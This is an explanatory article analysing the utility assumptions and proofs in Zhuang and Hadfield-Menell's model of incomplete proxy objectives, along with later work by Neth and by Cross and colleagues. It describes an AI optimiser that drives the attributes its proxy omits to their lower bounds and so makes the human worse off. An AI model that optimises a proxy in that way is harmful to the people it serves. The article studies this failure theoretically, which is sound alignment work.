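# Continuity and strict monotonicity of utility in alignment models

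## What the assumption says and why it was challenged

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them want. Much of its theory borrows the utility function from economics. This function gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for the states a person prefers. Proving a theorem with it requires some assumption about its shape, and alignment theorists often assume that it has no jumps (continuity) and that more of anything the person cares about always raises it (strict monotonicity). Human values may not have this shape, in which case a theorem that relies on it can be misleading.

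The best-known case is a theorem about incomplete goals in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. The paper examines when it is harmful to give an AI system an objective that leaves out part of what its designers care about. A NeurIPS reviewer called the paper's assumption about utility unjustified, but the conference accepted the paper, and later work has kept the assumption.

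### The 2020 model

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, each giving the level of one attribute, a measurable aspect of the world that the human cares about. The true utility U ranks states by assigning each one a single number. The human can change the world only through an AI system, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the robot. Listing everything that matters would take too much effort, so the human gives the robot a simpler function to maximise, the proxy utility, which depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The ones it leaves out are the unmentioned attributes.

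A constraint function C determines which states are possible. It takes the same list of L numbers, and a state s is feasible when C(s) ≤ 0. Raising any attribute raises C, so once C(s) reaches 0, one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

The robot then changes the state gradually. Every state along its path must be feasible, and in the long run proxy utility must approach the highest value that the feasible states allow, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path. The robot has no motive to harm anyone and no connection to true utility. It could be any algorithm that is good enough at raising proxy utility.

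Their worked example is a system that ranks posts for users. True utility is the sum of four attributes the designer cares about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent users' limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squared attributes at 100. Community well-being is very hard to measure, and the designer includes only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

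Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 6 and cannot fall below zero. True utility is then 16, and the squares add up to 80, which is below the cap. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality, first by using the remaining room under the cap and then by reducing diversity and well-being. True utility rises to 20, its highest feasible value, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy is only 10 at that point and can still rise. It reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. True utility is then also about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

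Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. First, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. Second, under a further condition on how true utility and the constraint fit together, the robot will eventually push the human's utility to or below any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. They also show that, under extra assumptions, the human can gain from the robot if it holds the omitted attributes constant or if the human keeps replacing the proxy as the world changes.

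### Continuous, strictly increasing, weakly increasing

The assumption takes up one sentence of the model section: U is "continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute".

A function is strictly increasing if raising any one attribute, with the others held fixed, always raises the function. In symbols, for every attribute i and every amount a > 0,

U(s₁, …, sᵢ, …, s_L) < U(s₁, …, sᵢ + a, …, s_L).

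For a saver who would always rather have one more pound, however rich she already is, satisfaction is strictly increasing in savings.

A utility function is weakly increasing in an attribute if raising that attribute never lowers utility but may leave it unchanged. For example, a second left shoe makes its owner neither better nor worse off without a second right shoe.

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the attributes change its value as little as one likes. For example, warming bath water slightly makes the bath only slightly more or less pleasant. An exam with a pass mark is different, since a single point can turn a fail into a pass.

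Continuity and strict monotonicity do not imply each other. A student's prospects can rise with every extra mark but still jump at the pass mark, which makes them strictly monotonic but not continuous. The pleasantness of a bath changes continuously with the water's temperature, but it is not monotonic because it falls once the water is too hot.

Strict increase is demanding because it must hold at every level of the attribute, for every size of increase, and whatever the other attributes happen to be. It fails if even one attribute stops mattering at some level. Combined with continuity, it also rules out giving any attribute absolute priority over another, an ethical commitment that is easy to miss. If a little more advertising revenue always makes the state better, and utility has no jumps, then some loss of community well-being is small enough for the extra revenue to outweigh it. The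 model therefore excludes the view that certain rights should not be sold at any price.

In the model, true utility and the constraint function must both be continuous and strictly monotonic. The theorems cover proxies that also have these properties.

### The reviews and the reply

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) questioned how the paper represents human values, according to the published reviews. Reviewer 2 quoted the sentence about U as an example of "unjustified assumptions" and complained that the paper did not connect its model of the human to existing ones, such as discrete choice and quantal response models. Discrete choice models are statistical models that estimate utility from people's choices among options described by attributes. Quantal response models describe people who choose better options more often than worse ones but make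 mistakes. Reviewer 2 suggested that working within one of these frameworks would have justified the paper's assumptions. Once a utility function has been fitted to real choices, data can support or contradict a claim about its shape. Reviewer 2 also doubted that anyone could write down the paper's model for a realistic problem, which would have millions of states.

Reviewer 1 thought the results were correct but worried that a casual reader would read too much into them, because the strict-increase assumptions were "doing a lot of work". To show this, the reviewer restated the theorems in plain prose, which made them sound almost obvious. The first theorem became roughly the claim that if moving in some direction always frees up utility to be gained in other directions, an optimal agent will move that way as far as it can. Reviewer 1 wanted a simpler setup, with a weighted sum as the utility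 function and a convex feasible region.

The ranking example supports Reviewer 1's point. Its constraint function is a sum of squares, which increases with each attribute only while that attribute is not negative. If the bounds on diversity and well-being were lowered to minus 1,000, the robot would still stop at zero, because a negative attribute uses up the users' attention just as a positive one does. True utility stays at about 14.1 however low the bounds go. The example therefore lacks the unbounded decline of the general theorem, because one of the three functions, the constraint function, is not strictly increasing everywhere.

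Reviewer 4 raised a more basic doubt, asking whether a fixed list of real numbers, mapped to one value, can capture human preferences at all. The reviewer pointed out that broad tasks tend to produce goals that are qualitative, involve competing aims or rank only some pairs of options. If a person has no ranking between two states, no single utility function represents that person's preferences, so the question of whether it increases does not arise. Reviewer 3 did not challenge the assumption and praised the paper for its general set of conditions, but criticized it mainly for the proposed remedies.

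In their reply, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell promised more context and justification for the human model. They argued that monotone, continuous utility functions are fairly standard in economics, where the theory of consumers and producers rests on maximising them, and that the paper could summarise economists' long-established theory of utility over several attributes. They conceded that there are other ways to model preferences and that this one fits some situations poorly, such as attributes with discrete values or bounded rationality (people's limited capacity to work out what is best for them). But they still found the assumption easy to understand, fairly expressive and mathematically clean.

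This is a fair defence of a modelling habit, but it is weak evidence about people. Much of consumer theory needs only local nonsatiation, a weaker condition than strict increase. It says that close to any bundle of goods there is another that the consumer likes better, and it allows for goods that the consumer would rather have less of. Economists also apply these functions mostly to things a person buys, and a shopper with too much flour can leave it in the cupboard. Many attributes of the world cannot be set aside in this way. The authors' claim that utility increases in every attribute looks safest for their own example, where they limited it to the designer's point of view. Even there it is debatable, because a feed of ever more diverse posts may at some point stop showing users anything they came for. The reply did not directly answer Reviewer 4's point about options that people cannot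 rank.

The authors' reply was enough for NeurIPS to accept the paper. Reviewer 1 raised the score to 7 because of the promised simplification, and Reviewer 4 also raised the score because the authors had offered to reframe the paper around a present-day problem. The meta-review published with the decision listed three concerns: how far the results apply to current systems, how transparent the conditions and results are, and a "more philosophical" one. It said that the reply could resolve the transparency concern and that the technical contribution outweighed the other two. It welcomed theory that works by "formalizing accepted lore", but did not endorse the assumption as a description of people.

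### What the final paper did with the objection

The final paper does not contain the promised justification. It states the assumption in the same words as the supplement to the submitted version, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), and neither text gives a reason for it. The closest either comes is a remark that higher values of the attributes go with more desirable states. The supplement prefaced this remark with "without loss of generality", which mathematicians use for a choice that does not restrict the result. That is right for some attributes. If less pollution is better, for example, one can measure clean air instead. But it is wrong for room temperature, where both more and less can be worse, so reversing the scale does not help. The final paper drops the phrase and keeps the assumption. The remark does not cover continuity in either version.

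Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell kept some of their other promises. The paper includes the ranking example, in which true utility is a simple sum, but the general theorems stayed in the main text, although the plan had been to move them to an appendix in favour of a simpler model. The related-work section now cites research on how to elicit preferences, as Reviewer 2 had asked. This includes a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons, whose model is closely related to today's discrete choice models. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite it only to illustrate that preference elicitation is an old problem, and never use it to tie their utility function to a model of how people choose. They leave limits on human rationality to future work.

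Later authors have mostly adopted the assumption unchanged. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, which reworks the 2020 model in detail, the philosopher Sven Neth writes that strict increase "captures the idea that features are good", where "features" means attributes. This explains the assumption and could serve as a definition of an attribute, but anyone who defines attributes this way must still show that everything people care about can be measured that way. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently, and they also assume without argument that human utility is strictly increasing and continuous. One of their sample attributes is the number of cats, so their model, read literally, implies that one more cat always makes the world better, however many there are already.

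The reviewers' complaints mix two questions that need different kinds of evidence. Reviewer 2 asked whether the assumption is true of a given model of human preferences. Answering that requires specifying the attributes, then examining either how people choose or the function a machine has learned from their judgements. Reviewer 1's remark raises the question of whether the conclusion depends on the assumption, which a reader can settle by working through the proofs.

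People may stop wanting more of some attribute, which would make strict monotonicity false, even though an incomplete proxy still causes harm. In that case the assumption was convenient but unnecessary, and a weaker one can replace it. Neth points out that the first theorem, in which every attribute the proxy omits falls to its lower bound, requires the proxy to be strictly increasing, but not true utility. A designer who wrote the proxy can check this by reading it, without knowing anything about human values.

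## Which steps of the proof need which assumption

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility, the proxy and the constraint function are all continuous and strictly increasing, but no single step of their proofs uses all of these assumptions. A reader can check each step by noting which property of which function it relies on, then trying to break the step with a function that lacks that property. The results about harm require very little of true utility and much more of the proxy and the constraint function.

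### An example with two attributes

An example from Neth is simple enough to follow through every step. A state has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the limit as the unit before it. In the best feasible state, both attributes are about 3.32 and utility is about 6.64. The designer cannot measure beauty and gives the robot x as a proxy for utility.

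The robot ends with y at its lower bound and x as high as the remaining budget allows. How bad this is depends on the bound:

| Lower bound of y | x at the proxy's maximum | True utility there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −3 | 4.31 | 1.31 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering y from 0 to −10 raises x by less than 0.08. This reduces the human's utility by almost ten units, but it increases the robot's proxy utility, which does not include y.

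### Theorem 1: where the unmentioned attributes end up

According to Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound there.

1. Lower k slightly. C is strictly increasing, so it falls, which leaves some room under the constraint.
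2. Raise a proxy attribute j. C is continuous, so a small enough increase fits into that room.
3. Compare the proxy before and after. It does not depend on k and is strictly increasing in j, so it has gone up.
4. The final state was therefore not the proxy's maximum. But the path has to approach the proxy's highest feasible value, and because the proxy is continuous, a path that converges must reach that value in its final state. This is a contradiction.

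In the example, the state (4, 2) uses the whole budget, since 16 + 4 = 20. Lowering y to 1 frees two units, which lets x rise to about 4.17. This kind of trade is possible as long as y is above its lower bound.

True utility appears in none of the four steps. Neth uses this to extend the theorem to correlated proxies, where the designer cares about one attribute but maximises another because the two usually go together. If true utility is x and the proxy is y, the robot drives x to its lower bound, even though true utility does not increase in y. Neth suggests that this helps explain why correlations disappear once someone optimises for the proxy.

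The proof also needs less from the other two functions than the theorem assumes. Step 1 lowers an attribute the proxy does not mention, so C has to be strictly increasing only in the unmentioned attributes. In the proxy attributes, it is enough for C to be continuous. For the proxy, local nonsatiation is enough, so it does not have to increase in every attribute it mentions. Local nonsatiation means that, close to any feasible state, some permitted change in the proxy attributes raises the proxy.

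Theorem 1 applies only if the robot's path has a final state. Neth notes that the feasible states, with the lower bounds included, form a compact (closed and bounded) set, so the proxy has a maximum. This is true of the example but not of every strictly increasing constraint. The function C = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ is continuous and strictly increasing but never reaches zero, so it allows every state. A robot that maximises x can then raise it forever, so its path has no final state and the theorem does not apply.

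Three changes to the set-up break the proof at different steps. The first is to restrict attributes to whole numbers. Suppose x and y count objects, cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 3x + y ≤ 7. The highest possible x is 2, which uses six of the seven units, so a robot that maximises x can stop at (2, 1), with y above its bound. Lowering y to 0 would free one unit, but another x requires three, so step 2 fails. C is still technically continuous, as is every function on a grid of whole numbers, but the proof also needs attributes that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The theorem remains roughly right here, because y cannot finish more than two units above its bound; three units would allow another x. The human also still loses. If true utility is x + y, the state (2, 1) has utility 3, while the feasible state (0, 7) has utility 7.

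A proxy with a satiation point, a level beyond which more adds nothing, breaks step 3. In the main example, the proxy min(x, 3) stops rising once x reaches 3. The robot may stop at (3, 3), where utility is 6 and y is well above its bound. But it may also end up at (3, 0), where utility is 3, or, if y can fall to −10, at (3, −10), where utility is −7, because the proxy has the same value in all three states. Harm is therefore no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible.

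Step 1 fails if an unmentioned attribute uses no resources. If beauty used none and the constraint were 2ˣ ≤ 20, lowering y would not allow a larger x, so the robot could leave y unchanged.

Step 3 also relies on the proxy leaving k out entirely. If the proxy is x + wy, with a positive weight w on beauty, lowering y by itself reduces the proxy, but the reduction may be too small to change the outcome. With a lower bound of 0, y still ends at 0 whenever w is 1/19 or less, just as it does when the proxy omits beauty. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that, for bounded feasible sets, some continuous, strictly increasing proxy will hold true utility at or below a level η in the long run exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has true utility η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In the example, the worst frontier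 states are the two corners, each with a true utility of 4.25.

This result concerns which proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues note that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. Their corollary about total catastrophe, where optimisation takes true utility to its lowest feasible value, does use the assumption that true utility is strictly increasing. The worst state must have no feasible state beneath it, meaning one with less of some attribute and no more of any other, because that state would be worse. In the example, (0, 0) lies beneath the corner (4.25, 0), so no such proxy can bring utility down to 0.

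### Theorem 2, first half: from Compactness to harm

Theorem 1 does not establish whether the human is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may be optimal. In a second example from Neth, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The robot maximizes y by driving x to its lower bound, which also maximizes the human's true utility.

To rule this out, Theorem 2 adds the Compactness condition, which requires that for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. A set is closed if it contains its boundary points, and bounded if it fits inside a finite box. The condition does not use the lower bounds on the attributes. Roughly, it means that moving far enough away from a good state will either violate the constraint or bring utility below u.

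The main example meets the condition because the constraint keeps both attributes below 4.33, so a feasible state with utility of at least 0 cannot have either attribute below −4.33. The second example does not meet it, because a state can move indefinitely along the line x + 2y = 4, through (−100, 52) and beyond, without violating the constraint or losing utility.

According to Theorem 2, Compactness holds if and only if proxy optimisation is harmful in this sense: for every utility level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy, and every attribute the proxy omits, a low enough bound on that attribute guarantees that the robot eventually pushes true utility to u or below.

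The first half of the proof starts from Compactness. For any utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, so the continuous proxy has a highest value on it, at some state p. Starting at p, the trade from Theorem 1 lowers an unmentioned attribute a little and raises a proxy attribute. If the unmentioned attribute's bound is low enough, the new state is feasible, and its proxy value is higher than at p. The robot has to approach the highest feasible proxy value, so at some point it must exceed the value at p. Whenever it does, true utility is below u, because no feasible state worth at least u has a higher proxy value than p.

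The example shows how low the bound on y has to be. For u = 0, the state p is about (4.318, −4.318), so any bound below −4.318 guarantees that utility ends below zero. Neth observes that a robot starting at (2, 2), where utility is 4, leaves the human slightly better off when y cannot fall below 0. With a bound below about −0.26, the human ends up worse off. If the robot starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, any bound below 2 leaves the human worse off.

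The printed proof contains a small slip. It defines the set of good states using the lower bound of the unmentioned attribute, and then requires that bound to be low enough. But lowering the bound enlarges the set, which could change p. Leaving that bound out when choosing p fixes the problem, because compactness already bounds the set in that direction.

The proof uses true utility only in the step that takes the highest proxy value on a compact set. No step assumes that more of an attribute is better. The proof would still hold if utility had ideal points, levels beyond which more of an attribute makes things worse, provided that the good states still formed a compact set.

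True utility does not need to be continuous either. Compactness requires only that utility be upper semicontinuous on the states C allows, which means that, for any given level, the allowed states with at least that much utility form a closed set. This permits some jumps. Suppose the human in the example gains a bonus of 5 whenever y is at least 2. Utility jumps at y = 2, but Compactness still holds, and the robot still drives y down.

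The set of good states must be bounded, but it need not be closed. If it isn't closed, we can add its boundary points, which still satisfy the constraint because C is continuous. The proxy has a maximum on the enlarged set, and the same trade raises the proxy above that maximum. So the only fact about human values that this half of the theorem needs is that the good states C allows do not extend without limit in any direction.

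The theorem looks less surprising once it is reduced to this. In the NeurIPS reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Reviewer 1 paraphrased it as something close to a tautology, that moving arbitrarily far must ruin utility unless there is a way to move arbitrarily far without ruining it. The reviewer had a point. Anyone applying the theorem should argue that good states run out in every direction, and this is the claim a sceptical reader should question. Evidence that people always want more of everything would not establish it, since utility in the second example is strictly increasing and the condition still fails.

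### The ranking example and the constraint

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with the system that ranks posts, and in the caption they attribute the eventual loss of utility to the conditions of Theorem 2. The example meets the Compactness condition, because the cap on the sum of squares confines the attributes to a ball of radius 10. But its constraint function is not increasing for negative attribute values, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

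The theorem's conclusion also fails there, since true utility ends at about 14.14 no matter how low the bounds are. This is below the original starting state's utility of 16 but above the utility of 12 at (2, 2, 4, 4).

Replacing the square of any negative attribute s with eˢ − 1 repairs the example. The constraint function stays continuous and becomes strictly increasing everywhere. If diversity and well-being can fall to −1,000, the robot now lowers them that far in exchange for a tiny gain in revenue and engagement, and true utility ends near −1,986. Both versions have the same true utility function and the same proxy, so the difference between a mild loss and an enormous one comes entirely from the constraint function. The reviewers said much less about that function than about the human's preferences.

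### Utility with a worst possible value

Neth raises two objections to Compactness. One is that the theorem does not cover harm at the bounds an attribute actually has, as the start at (2, 2) illustrates. The other is that Compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below, that is, every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's proof of the second objection supposes that utility never falls below some value m. The set of states that satisfy the constraint and have utility of at least m is then the set of all states that satisfy the constraint. That set is unbounded, because lowering an attribute never violates a strictly increasing constraint. Compactness therefore fails at the level m.

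This would exclude many reasonable views of value. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty. Bounding utility does not make the proxy safer. Neth applies a sigmoid to x + y, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. The best state then has a utility of about 0.999. At the proxy's maximum, utility is about 0.986, 0.79 or 0.003 when y's lower bound is 0, −3 or −10 respectively. Compactness fails, but the robot still destroys nearly all the value when the bound is −10.

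The objection is right about the condition as stated, but most of the first half of the theorem still holds, failing only at level 0, where there was nothing left to prove. The proof considers one level u at a time and uses compactness only at that level. With the sigmoid, the states with utility at least u still form a bounded set for every positive u, so a low enough bound guarantees that utility ends below any given positive number.

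This suggests that a weaker condition is enough: for each state the constraint allows, the allowed states that are at least as good form a bounded set. Then, for any such state, a low enough bound makes the robot end up somewhere worse. Unlike Compactness, the weaker condition depends only on how the human ranks states. Neth shows that changing the unit or zero point of utility preserves Compactness, but some order-preserving changes of scale do not. This is a problem for testing Compactness, because choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only a ranking. Neth replaces Compactness with what he calls balance conditions, which compare particular states with one another.

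### Theorem 2, second half: from harm to Compactness

The second half is the converse, that Compactness must hold if low bounds always lead to harm. The proof assumes that Compactness fails and tries to build a proxy and a path for the robot that keep true utility from staying low.

Since U and C are continuous, the good states form a closed set, so if Compactness fails, the set is unbounded. It then contains an infinite sequence of states along which some attribute k rises or falls without limit. If k rises, the proxy is k itself, and the robot visits the states in order. If k falls, the proxy covers all the other attributes. For each value of k in the sequence, the proof picks the best state with that value and assigns it the proxy value −k, so that the proxy grows as k falls. To extend these values to a function defined everywhere, the proof cites Tietze's extension theorem, which says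 that a continuous function on a closed set extends to a continuous function on the whole space.

The first of the argument's three gaps is that it ignores the lower bounds. In the second example, the path follows x + 2y = 4 while y grows and x falls without limit. If x cannot go below −100, the path ends at (−100, 52). The robot would go to (−100, 105), where utility is 110, so the conclusion happens to be correct, but the printed path does not reach that point.

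A more serious problem is that Tietze's theorem does not keep a function increasing. A function that is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 has continuous extensions that dip to −5 in between, and Theorem 2 is about strictly increasing proxies. The best-known theorem for extending functions that must respect an order is Nachbin's, which Ok (2023), in *Monotonic Extensions of Lipschitz Maps*, describes as a generalisation of Tietze's. It extends a continuous increasing function from a compact set, but guarantees only that the extension is weakly increasing. According to *Normally preordered spaces and utilities* (2011), Tietze's theorem for bounded functions on closed sets is the special case of order-preserving extension in which no two different points are ordered, so there is no monotonicity to preserve.

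*Extension of Monotonic Functions and Representation of Preferences* proves that strictly increasing functions can be extended in a wide class of spaces, including ordinary n-dimensional space, but it too starts from a compact set. The list of states in the proof cannot be compact, because the proxy values on it grow without limit and a continuous function on a compact set is bounded. So none of these theorems can simply replace Tietze's.

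The third gap is that the list may not be closed, in which case Tietze's theorem does not apply. Suppose the constraint is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 but true utility is x + 2ʸ, which is continuous and strictly increasing. Once y is very low, lowering it further barely reduces utility. Compactness fails because (0, y) has utility above 0 however low y is. As y falls through −10, −100 and −1,000, the best x for each value rises towards 4.32. The proof assigns these states the proxy values 10, 100 and 1,000, but no continuous function of x can grow without limit as x approaches 4.32. Here again the conclusion is true for a simpler reason, because with the proxy x, utility stays near 4.32 whatever the bound on y.

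This half of the proof uses the assumption that true utility is strictly increasing. The proof must show that the proxy values it assigns respect the order of the states, and it cites "the feasibility requirement" to do so. This works only if every state on the list uses up the whole constraint. The best state for a given k does, because any leftover room could go into another attribute and raise true utility.

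With only two attributes, x and y, a direct argument avoids all three gaps. Suppose the proxy x always becomes harmful once y's bound is low enough. With y at its bound, the robot ends at the highest x the constraint allows. Utility is increasing, so no other feasible state with the same y is better, and if the final state is bad, all feasible states with such a low y are bad. The same reasoning applies to the proxy y, so good states cannot have a very low x or a very low y. They cannot have an arbitrarily high x or y either, because then the robot could raise its proxy indefinitely without changing the other attribute, and the human would benefit. The good states are therefore bounded. With three or more attributes, a proxy may cover several of them at once, and the printed argument does not prove the converse in that case.

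None of the NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mentioned these gaps. Reviewer 3 skimmed the longer proofs, and Reviewer 4 did not check them in detail. The gaps matter little for most purposes. Citing the theorem as a warning about incomplete proxies requires only its first half. The second half matters to anyone who relies on the paper's claim that its conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, for example to argue that some incomplete proxy must be harmless because Compactness fails.

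### Proposition 1: a test for Compactness

Proposition 1 offers a way to check Compactness using derivatives. Its main concept is the sensitivity of an attribute, the slope of true utility in that attribute divided by the slope of the constraint function:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The sensitivity of attribute i is how much utility the human gains from using a little more of the constraint on it. In the main example, the sensitivity of x is 1/(2ˣ ln 2), which is about 0.36 at x = 2 and 0.09 at x = 4.

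Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness holds under three conditions. First, each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero. Second, true utility and the constraint function C are both additively separable, so each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece. Third, the slope of C in every attribute is at least some fixed positive number η.

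The test is sufficient but not necessary, and neither of the worked examples passes it. In the main example, the slope of the constraint, 2ˣ ln 2, shrinks towards zero as x falls, but Compactness holds anyway. In the ranking example, the slope is zero at zero and negative below it. The utility −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ with the constraint x + y ≤ 10 does pass. The second example from Neth, x + 2y with x + y ≤ 5, fails because its sensitivities are constant at 1 and 2, so the human would always trade x for y at the same rate.

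The printed proof shows that every ray from a starting state eventually leaves the set of good feasible states. This would not prove that an arbitrary set is bounded, since the strip between the curves y = x² and y = x² + 1 is unbounded even though every straight line leaves it. The proposition is still correct. Measuring each attribute by how much of the constraint it uses up turns the constraint into a plain sum. In these units, falling sensitivities make utility concave, so the good feasible states form a convex set, and a closed convex set that contains no ray is bounded. In the NeurIPS reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Reviewer 1 wondered whether the results might be linear ones in disguise and guessed that this was not quite true. For Proposition 1, the constraint is linear in the new units, but utility is not.

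The argument again does not require strict monotonicity. Each attribute's sensitivity must stay positive at low levels, so that further losses still reduce utility, but it may fall to zero at high levels. Additive separability is more restrictive. It means that the value of more happiness cannot depend on how much beauty there is, and Reviewer 1 called it "an incredibly strong assumption".

### Theorem 3: improvement near the starting state

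Theorem 3 gives conditions for using a proxy safely. The designer ranks the attributes by their sensitivity in the current state and puts the most sensitive ones into the proxy, which is true utility with all other attributes frozen at their current levels. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute outside the proxy only as much as a gain in the proxy requires. Under these conditions, every efficient move that raises the proxy also raises true utility, provided the robot stays close enough to the starting state.

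At (4, 2) in the main example, y is the more sensitive attribute, so the designer chooses it as the proxy. The robot raises y to 3 and lowers x to 3.58 to do so, which increases true utility from 6 to 6.58. Utility peaks when both attributes are at 3.32. If the robot continues to (2, 4), utility falls back to 6, and going further leaves the human worse off than at the start. The designer has to stop the robot or replace the proxy before that happens.

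In the proof, moving resources from less sensitive to more sensitive attributes brings a gain proportional to the size of the move. The error from treating utility and the constraint as linear is proportional to the square of the move, so the gain is larger for small moves. This argument requires second derivatives, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U and C are twice continuously differentiable. They also assume that U is concave, C is convex, and Compactness holds. The proof of Theorem 3 uses concavity once, to show that a rise in the proxy implies a positive first-order gain, but doesn't use convexity or Compactness. Both are used in a later result about reaching the best possible state, where *Avoiding the Midas Touch* uses Compactness to show that such a state exists.

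Here a jump in true utility does overturn the conclusion. At (2, 4), x appears to be the more sensitive attribute. Suppose the human also gains a bonus of 5 as long as y is at least 4. A robot with the proxy x lowers y to 3.99 and raises x to about 2.04, which improves the proxy but reduces true utility from 11 to about 6.03. A smaller reduction in y would also lose the bonus. Even a sharp bend in true utility, without a jump, can overturn the conclusion. If each unit of y is worth 1 above 4 but 11 below it, a designer who measures the slope by raising y will underestimate how much utility falls when y is reduced.

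Theorem 3 also requires someone to know the sensitivities. Reviewer 3 objected that computing them requires both the true utility function and the constraint function, and that a designer who had true utility could use it as the proxy. So Theorem 3, which is about benefit to the human, needs far stronger assumptions about true utility than the theorems about harm. The table lists what each argument uses, with the repairs described above.

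| Result | True utility | Proxy | Constraint function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Nothing | Continuous, locally nonsatiated, omits the attribute in question | Continuous, strictly increasing in the unmentioned attributes |
| Theorem 2, Compactness to harm | Good states that C allows are bounded, at the utility level in question | As for Theorem 1 | As for Theorem 1 |
| Theorem 2, harm to Compactness (as printed, with gaps) | Continuous, strictly increasing | Must be continuous and strictly increasing, but the construction does not ensure it | Continuous, strictly increasing in every attribute |
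| Proposition 1 | Differentiable, additively separable, with sensitivities that never rise, tend to zero and stay positive at low levels | No role | Differentiable, additively separable, slope of at least η in every attribute |
| Theorem 3 | Twice continuously differentiable, concave, with known positive sensitivities | True utility with the less sensitive attributes frozen | Twice continuously differentiable, positive slope in every attribute |

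## Weaker conditions that still make a proxy harmful

The theorems about harm assume little about true utility, so it is better to state the weakest claim about human values that implies the harm, and then test it. It rarely makes sense to start by testing whether people always want more of everything. Compactness is a poor candidate because it concerns states arbitrarily far from the present one and ignores how low each attribute can really fall. Neth proposes two conditions that compare only feasible states and use the actual lower bounds.

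### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out is above its lower bound.

By Theorem 1, if the robot's path converges to a final state s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in s*. In any best state, at least one of these attributes is above its bound. So s* is not a best state, and the proxy harms the human by leaving them with less utility than was possible.

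The human may still be better off than before the robot started. Actual Balance rules this out by requiring that some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound in the starting state s⁰, and that every feasible state with k at its lower bound is worse than s⁰. By Theorem 1, k is at its lower bound in s*, so U(s*) < U(s⁰).

Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may do better research overall by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, and Actual Balance allows for this. The condition requires only that papers of minimal significance would leave the department worse off than it is now, however many it published.

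Neth also concludes that true utility eventually drops below its starting level along the robot's path, which requires a further assumption about jumps in utility. In the two-attribute world with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the proxy x and lower bounds of 0, the human might gain a bonus of 5 whenever y is above zero. Utility is then 9 at (2, 2) and at most 4.25 when y is 0, so Actual Balance holds. But a robot that lowers y towards 0 without ever reaching it keeps the bonus, and utility approaches 9.25. Upper semicontinuity at the final state is enough to exclude such cases, so full continuity is not needed. If true utility is upper semicontinuous everywhere and the feasible states form a compact set, the path does not have to converge, because any state it repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to must maximise the proxy and so has k at its bound.

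Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because a best state is at least as good as the present one and so cannot have k at its bound. The converse is false, as the example starting at (2, 2) without the bonus will show.

Neither Compactness nor Minimal Balance implies the other. Neth changes the constraint to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so that each level of x uses eight times as much of the limit. True utility is x + 2y, and the proxy leaves out x. Compactness holds, but the best feasible state has x at its lower bound of 0, so Minimal Balance fails. If the lower bound were −1, the best state would have x at about −0.26 and Minimal Balance would hold. Conversely, a bounded utility function can satisfy Minimal Balance but violate Compactness.

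The conditions also differ in how much they depend on the utility scale. Unlike Compactness, Actual Balance still holds after any rescaling that preserves the order of the states, and Minimal Balance still holds after any that keeps the same states best. For instance, if the best state in the two-attribute world had a utility of 1 and every other state had 0, Minimal Balance would still hold, but Actual Balance would fail from (3, 3), because that state and the corner (4.25, 0) would be equally good.

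| Condition | What follows if the robot's path converges | Rescalings of utility that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | Utility ends at or below any chosen level, if the bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough | Changes of unit and zero point |
| Minimal Balance | The final state is not the best feasible one | Any that keep the best states the same |
| Actual Balance | The final state is worse than the starting state | Any that keep the order of states |

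Neth adds that the order behind Actual Balance need not be complete. The human must rank the present state above every feasible state with k at its bound, but need not rank those states against one another. This partly addresses Reviewer 4's worry, in the NeurIPS reviews, about options that people cannot compare.

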